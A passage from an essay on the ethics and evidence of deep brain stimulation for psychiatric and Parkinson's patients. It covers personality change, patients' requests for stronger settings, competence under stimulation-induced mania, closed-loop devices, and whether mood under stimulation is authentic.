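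Suicidal behaviour is no easier to interpret in OCD and depression than in Parkinson's. Six of the OCD studies reported suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths, and most could not determine the cause. For depression, *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* (Khosravi, 2025) gives a rate of 0.87 suicides per 100 person-years. Khosravi considers this comparable to earlier studies of brain stimulation and concludes that the evidence does not implicate DBS. These patients were at high risk of suicide before surgery, so the rate can't show whether stimulation raised or lowered that risk.

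### Who notices the change

The man in the filmed case laughed uncontrollably while denying that he was euphoric. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of psychological and ethical research, reports that caregivers often notice impulsivity or altered self-esteem more readily than patients do. Some patients recognise a change only later. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* describes one who had compulsive shopping urges after subthalamic DBS and afterwards called them "ridiculous".

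Studies that ask both patients and relatives find less disagreement than such cases suggest. *Triple perspective* reports that, six months after surgery, patients rated psychological improvement at 6.4 on average, caregivers at 6.1 and neurologists at 5.9. But averages can be close even when individual pairs disagree, as when some patients overrate their improvement and others underrate it.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, compared individual pairs. They asked 17 patients with DBS and their relatives to look back and judge whether 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Most patients and most relatives agreed that the patient had become less outgoing and more emotionally unstable. They disagreed about agreeableness, which covers traits such as helpfulness and trust. Eight patients thought theirs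 had increased, whereas seven relatives thought it had decreased. (The abstract gives four relatives.)

This disagreement is statistically significant, but the study is weak evidence about what DBS does. Patients had lived with their implants for a median of four years, so everyone was relying on memory, and the disease had had time to progress. Fewer than half of the patients said their movement had improved, which suggests the group was doing unusually badly.

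*Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (Levy, Zurawel and colleagues, 2023) reports assessments of 48 patients before and after surgery. Relatives' ratings of apathy and of problems with planning and self-control worsened, though the changes fell just short of statistical significance. Nine patients needed new antidepressants and four needed new antipsychotics. Yet all the patients and caregivers said the declines in thinking, behaviour and speech were tolerable, given the overall improvement. Relatives can therefore provide useful reports of a side effect even when they think the treatment was worthwhile.

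### The dispute over personality change

In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen disputed many ethicists' assumption that DBS could change a patient's personality. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers, which relied heavily on single cases, but few first-hand studies of patients. They also worried that patients who read exaggerated warnings might refuse a treatment that would help them.

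*Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) summarises a set of replies published in the journal *Neuroethics*. Bluhm and Cabrera argued that the search terms were too narrow, that randomized trials are bad at detecting rare side effects, and that case reports can show what a change is like for the patient. Snoek and colleagues objected that the original paper failed to distinguish between personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and the self. They added that DBS can matter ethically even when it is only one of several causes.

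Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, suggested getting better evidence by comparing the same patient under different settings. Mosley and colleagues came close to this with ten Parkinson's patients who had developed psychiatric or behavioural symptoms after surgery, three of whom had no psychiatric history. The symptoms eased when clinicians adjusted the stimulation or moved an electrode. The title of Mosley and colleagues' paper quotes the warning "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down", and some of the patients felt that DBS had brought back a younger, more energetic self.

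Other replies supported Gilbert's scepticism. Kubu and colleagues reported that families attributed larger and more negative changes to Parkinson's disease than to DBS. In *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams*, they shared the concern about unjustified fear. Thomson and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians. Those treating movement disorders had often seen personality changes in the first three months, mostly temporary. Those treating psychiatric conditions described none, perhaps because mood changes in psychiatric patients are easy to mistake for recovery.

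Much of this dispute was about missing data, and a later study supplied some. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), patients named the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as their humour or kindness. The patients and their care partners rated these before surgery and again 6 and 12 months afterward. Forty-nine pairs completed the study.

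On average, both patients and care partners reported that the valued characteristics had become stronger. At six months, 23 patients reported a meaningful increase in at least one characteristic, and four reported a meaningful decrease. Care partners reported increases in 21 patients and decreases in four. The changes were unrelated to improvement in movement.

This is better evidence than retrospective interviews, and it counts against the idea that DBS commonly takes away what patients value in themselves. But four patients in 49 is still 8 percent, and because the group was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent. The study also had no unoperated comparison group, and its main measure covered only traits that patients feared losing, so it would have missed new problems such as gambling.

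Gilbert and colleagues were therefore right that the early literature contained little evidence about how often personality changes, but their critics were also right that individual cases can establish a cause, as the filmed test did. Patients need to know that stimulation can change personality and what is known about how often it does. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers, few of whom seemed aware beforehand that personality change was a risk.

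### What closed-loop trials have measured

The scoping review of qualitative studies found reports of changed behaviour and personality particularly among users of continuous, non-adaptive DBS. Far fewer people have used adaptive devices, so this does not mean that adaptive devices are safer. ADAPT-PD recorded side effects in general, but its main comparisons concerned movement, energy use and quality of life. None of the closed-loop trials described earlier was designed to compare rates of hypomania, gambling or apathy under closed-loop and continuous stimulation.

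Adaptive stimulation could help by delivering less current on average. It could also cause brief episodes that are hard to trace, because the amplitude rises and falls without anyone noticing. A clinician who tests the upper limit for only a few minutes might miss a delayed reaction like that of the man in the filmed case, who was calm when his settings changed but agitated 15 minutes later. The device would not detect such a reaction from beta power either, because beta power is only weakly related to mood.

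UCSF's trial in bipolar II disorder is well suited to studying hypomania because its participants are prone to it. But if closed-loop stimulation caused hypomania in one patient in ten, a trial with ten participants would have a 35 percent chance of producing no cases.

### When stimulation stops

DBS seems to suppress depression rather than cure it. Khosravi reports that a few patients relapsed when their batteries ran down and improved after doctors replaced them. *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression* (Runia, Mol and colleagues, 2025) cites accidental interruptions as part of the evidence that the long-term benefit is more than a placebo effect. Lowered expectations can't explain a relapse that starts before the patient learns that the battery is flat.

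When treatment continues, the benefit can last for many years. Cid-Rodríguez, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, followed 30 people with OCD for an average of ten years. Of the 15 who had responded after one year, 14 were still responders at the last assessment. But the study included only patients who had stayed in the same department's care for at least three years, so its results don't cover people who lost access to treatment.

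Patients can lose access when a trial ends or a company closes. The best-known cases involve implants for other conditions. Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 and left more than 700 patients without technical support. When NeuroVista ran out of money, a woman in Australia with epilepsy had to give up the company's implant, which warned her of seizures, although she wanted to keep it.

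Someone with a depression implant would also risk a relapse. A closed-loop device may be especially hard for another clinic to take over. A surgeon can replace a battery, but the San Francisco patient's treatment also depends on a marker that one research team found in her brain, and on people who know how to check whether the marker still works.

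## Who sets the target, and how happy is too happy

A doctor who treats tremor knows what to aim for, because the normal amount is roughly none. Mood has no such endpoint. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of them from adaptive DBS trials. One said the most interesting and challenging question was what to define as "normal" for mood and anxiety. Doctors have already had to answer that question for individual patients with open-loop devices, some of whom disagreed.

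### A request for more

A 33-year-old German man had lived for years with severe OCD and generalized anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When his stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik reset it at a hospital in Tübingen while the man rated his mood from 1 to 10 at each setting. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells it.

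| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | How he reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V | 2 | 8 | Not much happened |
| 2 V | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 V | About normal (no figure) | About normal (no figure) | Accepted it as a compromise |
| 4 V | 10 | None | "Like being high on drugs" |
| 5 V | No figure | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

His happiness reached the top of the scale at 4 volts. At 5 volts, most of his anxiety returned, along with an ecstasy he could barely control. A closed-loop device that raised the voltage when anxiety was high would have worked well up to 4 volts. But if it had ever reached 5, it would have measured an anxiety of 7 and kept raising the voltage until it hit the cap. An anxiety reading of 6 or 7 calls for more stimulation at 2 volts but less at 5, so the reading alone can't determine whether to raise or lower the voltage.

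A rule that maximized happiness or minimized anxiety would have set the stimulation at 4 volts. Synofzik and the patient agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient's happiness and anxiety near normal and would not drain the $5,000 battery too quickly.

The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher voltage after all. He felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall. The man gave in. Soon afterward he stopped coming to his checkups, and the clinic lost track of him.

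Synofzik had good reason not to send him home on 4 volts. His anxiety had returned at the next step up, and the ratings came from a single session. Effects can also take time to appear, as with the delayed agitation of the Parkinson's patient in the filmed case. But the man had asked to be a little happier, and the reasons for refusing him were mostly reasons against rapture. The team could have tried a setting slightly above 3 volts for two weeks, with a relative watching and a fixed date for his return. They could even have blinded the trial. *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* describes a study of three depressed patients in which researchers changed the voltage at the same site double-blind, in steps of 1 volt from 0 to 5.

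Synofzik and his colleagues saw nothing necessarily unethical in using stimulation to make people happier. They objected that nobody had shown it to be good for those people, and that it was expensive: about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. The expense is a strong argument against implanting a healthy person. It matters much less for a man who already has the implant, since the main extra expense would come from needing his next battery operation sooner. The energy in each pulse rises with the square of the voltage, so a 4-volt pulse uses nearly 80 percent more energy than a 3-volt one.

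### Treating illness and selling happiness

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys had a patient, a young woman with OCD, who had as many compulsions after her operation as before but suddenly felt very happy at certain settings. She asked him to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, and he switched the device off. He argued that doctors should not be "in the business of trading happiness". *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) takes the case from a newspaper interview with Denys and gives no scores for mood or compulsions.

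Whether her happiness falls outside medicine depends on how health is defined, and Schermer compares three definitions. If health is normal functioning, as Boorse and Daniels hold, a treatment that leaves her compulsions in place has not made her healthier. Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals. Happiness is a common goal, so on his view the stimulation may have improved her health. But his view also implies that an athlete whose great ambition is the high jump is unhealthy if she cannot jump high enough. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which would make almost any improvement in a person's life a medical matter.

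Schermer concludes that the goals of medicine leave doctors some discretion. Doctors already prescribe beta blockers for stage fright and perform cosmetic surgery, though this does not prove that they should. The better reasons for restraint, according to Schermer, are that surgical skill is scarce and that doctors are not experts on how people should live. The scarcity matters little here, because the surgeons had already operated. An ethics code that Schermer quotes allows such surgery only to "restore normal function and relieve patients' distress and suffering". Denys's patient had not regained normal function, but by her own account she was in much less distress.

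Schermer mentions that her happiness could also have been a symptom of mania or the lifting of an accompanying depression. Relieving depression is ordinary treatment, but specialists disagree about where that treatment ends. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped pioneer DBS for depression, told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. She sees depression as an active psychological pain, which a doctor removes without adding anything pleasant. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist at the University of Bonn, considers the inability to feel pleasure the central symptom, so for him increasing a depressed patient's pleasure is treating the disease. Mayberg could therefore see enhancement in a rise in mood score that Schläpfer would call treatment.

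The line is clearer for healthy people. Hariz and Amadio (2015), in *The New Era of Neuromodulation*, call DBS for enhancement ethically indefensible because the technology is incompletely understood, and would rather give more patients access to it. Their argument does not settle what a doctor should do when someone with a legitimate implant likes one of its side effects.

Schermer also asks whether the woman was better off. Schermer adopts the philosopher L. W. Sumner's account of welfare, in which a life goes well if the person is satisfied with it, knows the facts about it and judges it by her own values. So the woman would have to know that the current was causing her mood and that her compulsions were as disabling as ever. Schermer thinks she would probably not endorse such a life, but allows that she might if the alternative was to be disabled and miserable.

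Whether it was right to switch off the stimulation therefore depends on what else Denys could offer her, which is unclear from the interview. If there were still promising settings to try, the team was right to move on. Her compulsions had not eased directly after the operation, and they might have eased later. But if nothing else worked, switching off the stimulation left her with all her compulsions and took away her one improvement. In that case, a general view about the purpose of medicine is a weak reason to overrule her.

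### A patient in charge of the dial

Synofzik and his colleagues defended their refusal by pointing out that patients do not calibrate their own heart pacemakers. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own disposition. The Tübingen session partly supports this, because the man's reports were the only measure of his mood and he noticed himself that 5 volts was too much. But people can be wrong about how they feel, as the man in the filmed case probably was when he denied being euphoric. And a patient who describes a feeling accurately may still misjudge how months of it will affect them.

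*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a case where this went very badly. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus for chronic pain and could set the strength of the stimulation herself. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, especially when she kept it at 75 percent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical description at length.

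At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used on the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more stimulation. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heart rhythm. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

Some of the team's measurements pointed to harm. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, her verbal abilities declined and the stress hormone cortisol rose. The brain scans looked more encouraging, because the right side of her brain had been using less glucose than the left and stimulation reversed this imbalance. A system designed to correct the imbalance could have counted each session as a success.

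Portenoy and colleagues conclude from the case that DBS can be addictive. One patient cannot show how often this happens. Mayberg expects it wherever doctors stimulate the reward system, and predicts "people who demand more and more current". Schläpfer disagrees, saying his group has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract in the reward system, and that the worst reaction to too much current has been a tingling like that from too much coffee. So the risk may depend on the exact site stimulated.

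The woman sometimes begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but after a short break she always demanded it back. A doctor who followed her latest request would have returned it every time, and so would a system that learned from user approval. A doctor would have respected her judgement more by agreeing on limits with her while she wanted them, and keeping to them when she changed her mind.

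### Asking a patient whose treatment causes mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after starting subthalamic stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors in the Netherlands adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer move well enough to leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both the mania and the movement problems, so they had to decide which of the two states to consult him in.

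The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind or, with stimulation, on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors judged him competent with the stimulation off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares this choice to an advance directive, such as one in which someone with early dementia decides about care they will later be unable to judge. Unlike someone with dementia, though, the man would lose his competence as soon as the stimulation resumed and could regain it whenever someone turned it off. Glannon infers that the man's doctors should offer to pause the stimulation later and ask him again. If he competently refused such pauses in advance, they would have to respect that too.

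Glannon argues that depression or desperation does not by itself make a person incompetent, so the man could have been competent even if he chose out of despair at being bedridden. This is convincing, but the man still had no neutral state from which to choose. He could not weigh the options at all under stimulation, and without it he was suffering from one and had to judge the other from memory. The doctors were right to ask him while he was unstimulated because he could then understand the question, even though his condition surely influenced his answer.

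However, pausing the stimulation does not always restore judgement. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose family at first welcomed the change in him, because he was out with friends or fishing instead of watching television. Nine months after surgery, clinicians switched on more electrode contacts to treat remaining symptoms. A week after he left hospital, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to come back for an adjustment, and he saw a psychiatrist only after the police had stopped him for dangerous driving. By then he believed that his DBS clinicians were conspiring against him. His mania continued after the stimulation was stopped. An agreement to pause stimulation and ask the patient again therefore has to specify what happens if the patient refuses to come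 in, and how long to wait after the pause before treating an answer as competent.

The concern that stimulation may have produced a request applies more to Denys's patient than to the man in Tübingen. She made her request while the stimulation was making her happy. Schermer argues that a change of mood alone does not make a patient incompetent, and that it would be reassuring if she approved of the change with the device both on and off. Denys could have asked her again once it was off. The man in Tübingen asked for more at 3 volts, when he felt about normal. He may have wanted to feel as he had at 4 volts, but the stimulation was not making him euphoric when he asked.

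A doctor doesn't have to agree to a request, even from a fully competent patient. Schermer points out that respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted interventions but does not entitle them to whatever they want. This supports Synofzik's decision better than Denys's, because Synofzik declined to add something, whereas Denys removed something his patient wanted to keep.

### Whether a steady high mood dulls the response to events

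Synofzik also argued that good events should still be able to feel good. If the man already rates his happiness at 10, a promotion or the birth of a child cannot raise the rating, but this may be only a limit of the scale, and he might still feel the difference. Nobody tested this, because he spent only part of one session at 4 volts. The woman with the pain implant lost interest in her husband and children, but she was stimulating herself compulsively at varying strengths, so we can learn little from her case about a steady, moderately raised mood.

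A study could test the claim by having patients spend some weeks at each of two settings, without knowing which, and rate their mood after good and bad events. If the higher setting dulled their responses, their ratings would be higher on average and vary less from event to event. Researchers who reported only the average would miss the reduced variation.

A closed-loop device could dull emotional responses even with a modest target. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed a researcher who imagined a patient having a great weekend at a family wedding. Because its accepted range is too narrow, the device misclassifies the good mood as hypomania and turns the stimulation down, and the patient becomes depressed again or has more OCD symptoms. A mood target therefore needs both a level and a range around it wide enough to allow for grief and celebration.

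### What patients can adjust today

Clinicians make most of these decisions under Medtronic's current controls. The table combines Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* (January 2025) with the company's description of its adaptive system, *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* (July 2025).

| Control | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Stimulation on or off | Patient, who should talk to a clinician first |
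| Choice between preset programmes | Patient, if the clinician has created them |
| Strength up or down | Patient, if the clinician has enabled it |
| Return to the clinician's settings | Patient |
| Adaptive mode paused or resumed | Patient |
| Thresholds for the brain signal | Clinician |
| Minimum and maximum strength in adaptive mode | Clinician |

A patient can therefore leave the loop but cannot change its target, which concerns movement rather than mood. Even the simplest control can be misused. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation from switching his stimulator off and on. But removing the switch would be worse, because a patient needs some way to stop a device that is doing harm.

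Many patients do not want more control than this. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked 52 people with Parkinson's how much control they wanted over their settings, before surgery and three and six months after. The researchers expected patients to want more control over time, but they wanted less, while their sense of control over their lives increased. Among the 39 whose interviews the team analysed in full, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 54 to 77 percent. Many said they trusted the clinical team.

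These patients were being treated for movement problems, and in practice could only turn the device on or off. The limited evidence suggests that people feel much the same about a device that sets their mood. Merner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein and others, based on focus groups with eight people and interviews with seven, all of whom had DBS for depression or OCD. Most did not want to be the main person in charge of their settings.

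Some researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues would give patients with essential tremor more freedom to adjust their own stimulation, but hesitated to do so for OCD, where the electrodes often sit in the reward circuitry. One proposed that the device alert patients when it is about to reduce stimulation, and let them override it. With that alert and override, the wedding guest could have kept the good weekend, within an upper limit set by the clinician.

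## Whether the feelings and choices are still the person's own

An override like the wedding guest's helps only if the person notices that the device is lowering a good mood. Without an alert, the guest might blame tiredness or a relative's tactless remark. The problem concerns authenticity, the degree to which a person's feelings and choices are their own. It also concerns agency, the capacity to act for reasons and to recognise the resulting actions as one's own.

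Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) question whether their feelings and behavior are still their own. In *Does Closed-Loop DBS for Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders Raise Salient Authenticity Concerns?*, Dasgupta, Schönau and colleagues (2021) quote two patients who had fixed rather than closed-loop stimulation. One, who had OCD and whose sex drive changed after implantation, said "that really wasn't me". The other could no longer separate themselves from the depression and the device, and said "I'm not sure, frankly, who I am".

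### Three accounts of authenticity

Dasgupta and colleagues discuss a standard case in which a man with Parkinson's disease becomes manic under stimulation and takes up gambling. While the device is on, he insists that the gambler is his real self and that his earlier, cautious self was false. They then ask how to understand him if he rejects the gambling self once the device is off.

On the essentialist view, each person has a fixed core, and feelings and choices are authentic when they fit it. On this view, the man's gambling was not really his own. The view works well for sudden changes but poorly for long illness. The first San Francisco patient had been depressed since childhood, so if her past defines her true self, her recovery made her less authentic. A defender could say that her true self lay beneath the depression, but would need a way to identify it without simply choosing the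 traits that people approve of. Dasgupta and colleagues wonder whether anyone would have objected if the gambling man had become more thoughtful and loving instead. Brown (2019), in *Modulating Agency*, adds that people behave differently with their families than with old friends, and that neither version is obviously the real one.

Existentialists hold that people create themselves through their choices and may remake themselves at any time. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a lazy student who becomes hard-working with the help of a mindfulness technique. But the student worked at her change, whereas the gambler's came from the stimulation. He could still make the change his own by thinking it over and deciding to live that way, which makes this view similar to the third.

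On the third account, a feeling or desire is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection. It draws on Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people can want, or not want, to be moved by their desires. This account works well for treatment, because a patient can endorse a mood that an electrode helps to produce. Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* mentions a Dutch man with OCD who developed a passion for Johnny Cash under stimulation and went back to the Beatles and Dutch-language songs whenever his batteries ran down. The stimulation clearly affected his taste, but if he was happy to be a Johnny Cash fan, it is hard to see what was inauthentic about it.

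The weakness of the endorsement account is that stimulation can alter a patient's reflection on a desire as well as the desire itself. If a patient approves of a change with the device on but not with it off, the account needs a further rule to decide which judgment counts. Dasgupta and colleagues describe neurologist and philosopher Eran Klein's proposal for a "Ulysses contract", in which patients state before surgery which behaviours should lead clinicians to switch the device off, even if the patients later object. This gives priority to the patient's earlier judgment, which is reasonable for ruinous gambling but would be absurd for a new love of Johnny Cash's music.

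### When authenticity and autonomy conflict

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer argued in 2013 that DBS can force a choice between authenticity and autonomy. Autonomy here means understanding the options and choosing freely among them. Someone may choose this way and still feel like a stranger to themselves, or may feel entirely themselves while their judgement is poor. Brown explains that Kraemer does not treat feeling authentic as always good or feeling alienated as always bad. A patient who starts to feel distant from a life dominated by illness may be making progress, and one who feels authentic may have changed in ways their family can't accept.

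The conflict could be severe for the Dutch patient who chose to live on a psychiatric ward, because he was competent to make decisions only with the stimulation off. If he felt most himself with it on, he could make those decisions only when he felt less like himself.

Some philosophers deny that autonomy and authenticity can conflict, because they think a choice that doesn't fit a person's true self cannot be autonomous. But Dasgupta and colleagues point out that acting on this view would give clinicians some power to overrule competent patients whose choices did not match their past. Dasgupta and colleagues would instead use autonomy to determine who decides, and respond to feelings of inauthenticity with extra care. This policy is safer because doctors and courts have an established way to assess competence, but nobody has one for identifying a true self. A patient's sense of being someone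 else would still be a good reason to review the settings.

### Agency with help from others

In Brown's summary, Françoise Baylis sees identity as a story that people keep revising, though other people limit which versions they can maintain. She rejects the idea of a true self that stimulation could disturb. For her, the danger of deep brain stimulation is that patients may contribute less to their own stories.

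Goering, Klein, Dougherty and Widge applied a similar idea to closed-loop psychiatric DBS in 2017. On their relational account, people exercise agency with the support of others, who help them work out what they feel and act on it, and a device can be part of that support.

*The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Boulicault, Goering and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such support. It draws on interviews with seven people who had DBS for depression or OCD and, separately, with seven of their relatives. One man had not realised he was getting better until his wife and daughter remarked that he was smiling more. He found hearing this "kind of healing".

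Relatives can also undermine a patient's agency. When one woman was furious about a house sale that was going badly, her husband asked whether her stimulator was on. She felt she was "allowed to be agitated if there's a good reason", and she could not ask him the same question. He admitted to secretly checking her controller while she slept. Another woman told her partner that her device was on and charged, and that she simply thought he was an idiot.

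Brown argues that some users form a working partnership with the device. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a commentary on Brown's account, describes the stimulators in that account as more than props but less than full fellow agents, and says users must sometimes "negotiate and collaborate" with them. That overstates what current implants can do. The woman could tell her husband about the house sale, and he could admit that she had a point, but an implant that classified her anger as a symptom could not take her reason into account.

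*Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, a reply to Goering and colleagues, calls for clearer concepts of agency and identity. This is fair, because agency includes both the ability to act and the sense that one's actions are one's own, and an implant can affect the two differently. A patient may get out of bed, work and see friends again, yet be less sure that they are the one doing these things.

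### What a closed loop adds

Fixed stimulation makes it easier for patients to understand their own moods because it stays constant. If a patient's mood drops one afternoon and the settings have not changed, something other than a change in stimulation caused the drop, unless the device has failed. Patients can't make this inference with closed-loop stimulation, because it varies. An upsetting phone call can lower a patient's mood directly, and it can also change the marker, which changes the stimulation. The San Francisco patient could not feel her bursts of stimulation, so she could not have separated the two influences by paying closer attention to her feelings.

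The patient's own account also matters less in a closed loop because the device gets its feedback from neural data instead, as *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* points out. Dasgupta and colleagues add that a clinician may be able to check that the device is responding correctly to its readings but may not be able to change its programming much. A patient who complains of not feeling like themselves might then be told, accurately, that the device is working as designed.

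Antidepressants and fixed stimulation raise the same doubt to some extent. Jon Nelson, who has DBS for depression, felt wonderful for about six weeks after surgery and then became low. He emailed his psychiatrist to ask whether the researchers had secretly switched his device off. Science News reports that he was told it was "absolutely on."

The reply ruled out the explanation Nelson feared, but a closed-loop user would have learned much less from it. Even if a log showed 280 bursts the day before, the user could not tell whether they had contributed to the low mood or only followed it, because a working device is supposed to stimulate more on bad days. To find out, researchers would have to make the device skip some bursts at random and compare what happened next. The doubt is therefore not new, but a closed loop makes it considerably harder to resolve.

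Dasgupta and colleagues also argue that people can stop taking pills but may be unable to stop a closed-loop device. This depends on the design, since Medtronic's patients can pause adaptive mode. They also point out that a drug cannot change how it works halfway through treatment to avoid an unwanted effect, whereas a closed-loop device might adjust itself so that the user never feels alienated. This possibility is more worrying, because feeling alienated is sometimes how patients discover that something has changed. The person with OCD objected to the new sex drive because it felt foreign. If a device had removed only that feeling, the patient would have kept the new sex drive without objecting to it.

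Some of the chapter's other concerns are less specific to closed loops. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a depressed patient who used to exercise to improve their mood may stop once a device improves it for them. A pill that worked well could have the same effect. They also expect closed-loop devices to bring benefits, including fewer of the trial-and-error adjustments that frustrate patients, and relief from symptoms that had kept patients from feeling like themselves. They still answer yes to the question in their title, and the strongest reason is that the dose changes without the patient feeling it.

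### Grief or relapse

Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a patient who cannot cry at a funeral and does not know whether the device is responsible. Suppose she has a closed-loop implant for depression and the funeral is her mother's. In the following weeks, she sleeps badly, eats little and enjoys nothing. A relapse could look much the same on the Hamilton scale. If researchers matched her marker to symptoms like these, the marker may rise in both grief and relapse, and the device will then treat her mourning as a relapse.

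Existing markers offer little protection against this. The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a model from Sameer Sheth's laboratory that predicted the severity of depression from brain recordings. The team built it using recordings and self-ratings from three patients over nine days in hospital. Fast activity in one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, predicted severity in all three. The patients would have had good and bad hours in that time but probably no bereavement, so nobody knows how the model would classify grief. The slower marker that Alagapan and colleagues developed should not change much with one bad afternoon, but mourning can last for months, and they did not train the marker to distinguish it from illness.

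Anger poses the same difficulty. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a user who is angry about racial injustice and whose device was trained on people who never experienced such injustice. The device might treat the anger as a malfunction. In both examples, something that happened in the world makes the feeling appropriate, but the electrode records only the brain's response.

How much the bereaved woman would lose depends on which account of authenticity we accept. On the essentialist view, a daughter who loved her mother would grieve, so muted grief is false to who she is. On the endorsement view, the loss depends on what she wants. She may want to feel her grief fully, or she may be grateful for help getting through the funeral. The endorsement view is more convincing here, because mourners without implants also differ in this, and some take a sedative. But it requires someone to ask her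 what she wants, and a device that can act on her answer.

Forbidding treatment during grief would also be a mistake. A death can set off depression, and someone with her history is at particular risk. The American diagnostic manual used to exclude most people from a diagnosis of major depression during the first two months after a death. The fifth edition dropped this rule in 2013, partly out of concern that people who needed treatment would not get it. Even when psychiatrists ask about the death, they can find it hard to tell grief from depression.

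One compromise would be to hold the stimulation at its average level from the weeks before the death, while she sees her psychiatrist more often. She would keep her treatment, but the device would not increase stimulation in response to her grief. Because her dose would be constant again, she could be more confident that changes in how she felt were not coming from the device. No trial seems to have tested such a setting.

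DBS at a fixed dose does not appear to abolish sadness. The psychologist Shannon O'Neill, who works with Nelson and other patients at Mount Sinai in New York, told Science News that people who have been severely depressed for years must relearn how to recognise and tolerate ordinary sorrow. Nelson became low with his device on. But sorrow under a constant dose is weak evidence that people would still feel it with a device that increases the dose whenever sorrow appears.

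### What patients report

Another reply to these worries is that depression was distorting the patient's feelings long before the implant. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New publication by Christian Ineichen and Markus Christen* outlines a response to Goering and colleagues that starts from the disease processes in psychiatric illness. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers, before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. One of its main themes was how the illness itself affected the way patients saw themselves. The untreated state is therefore not a neutral standard for deciding which feelings are authentic.

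Many patients say that treatment makes them feel more like themselves. In *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains*, Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people about six months after surgery in trials of adaptive DBS. The participants had Parkinson's disease, OCD, Tourette's syndrome, essential tremor or dystonia. Eight said they had returned, or were returning, to who they had been before the disorder, and 11 noticed no change in their identity. Eighteen described gains in autonomy, and nobody regretted the operation. One participant with OCD had no earlier identity to return to, which is a problem for any theory that defines authenticity by a person's past.

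These reports are good evidence that patients welcome the treatment, but weaker evidence that every feeling under stimulation is the patient's own, because the gambling man also said he had found his real self. Small interview studies are also better at showing the range of patients' experiences than how common each one is. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience*, for example, chose 18 people with OCD to be as different from one another as possible.

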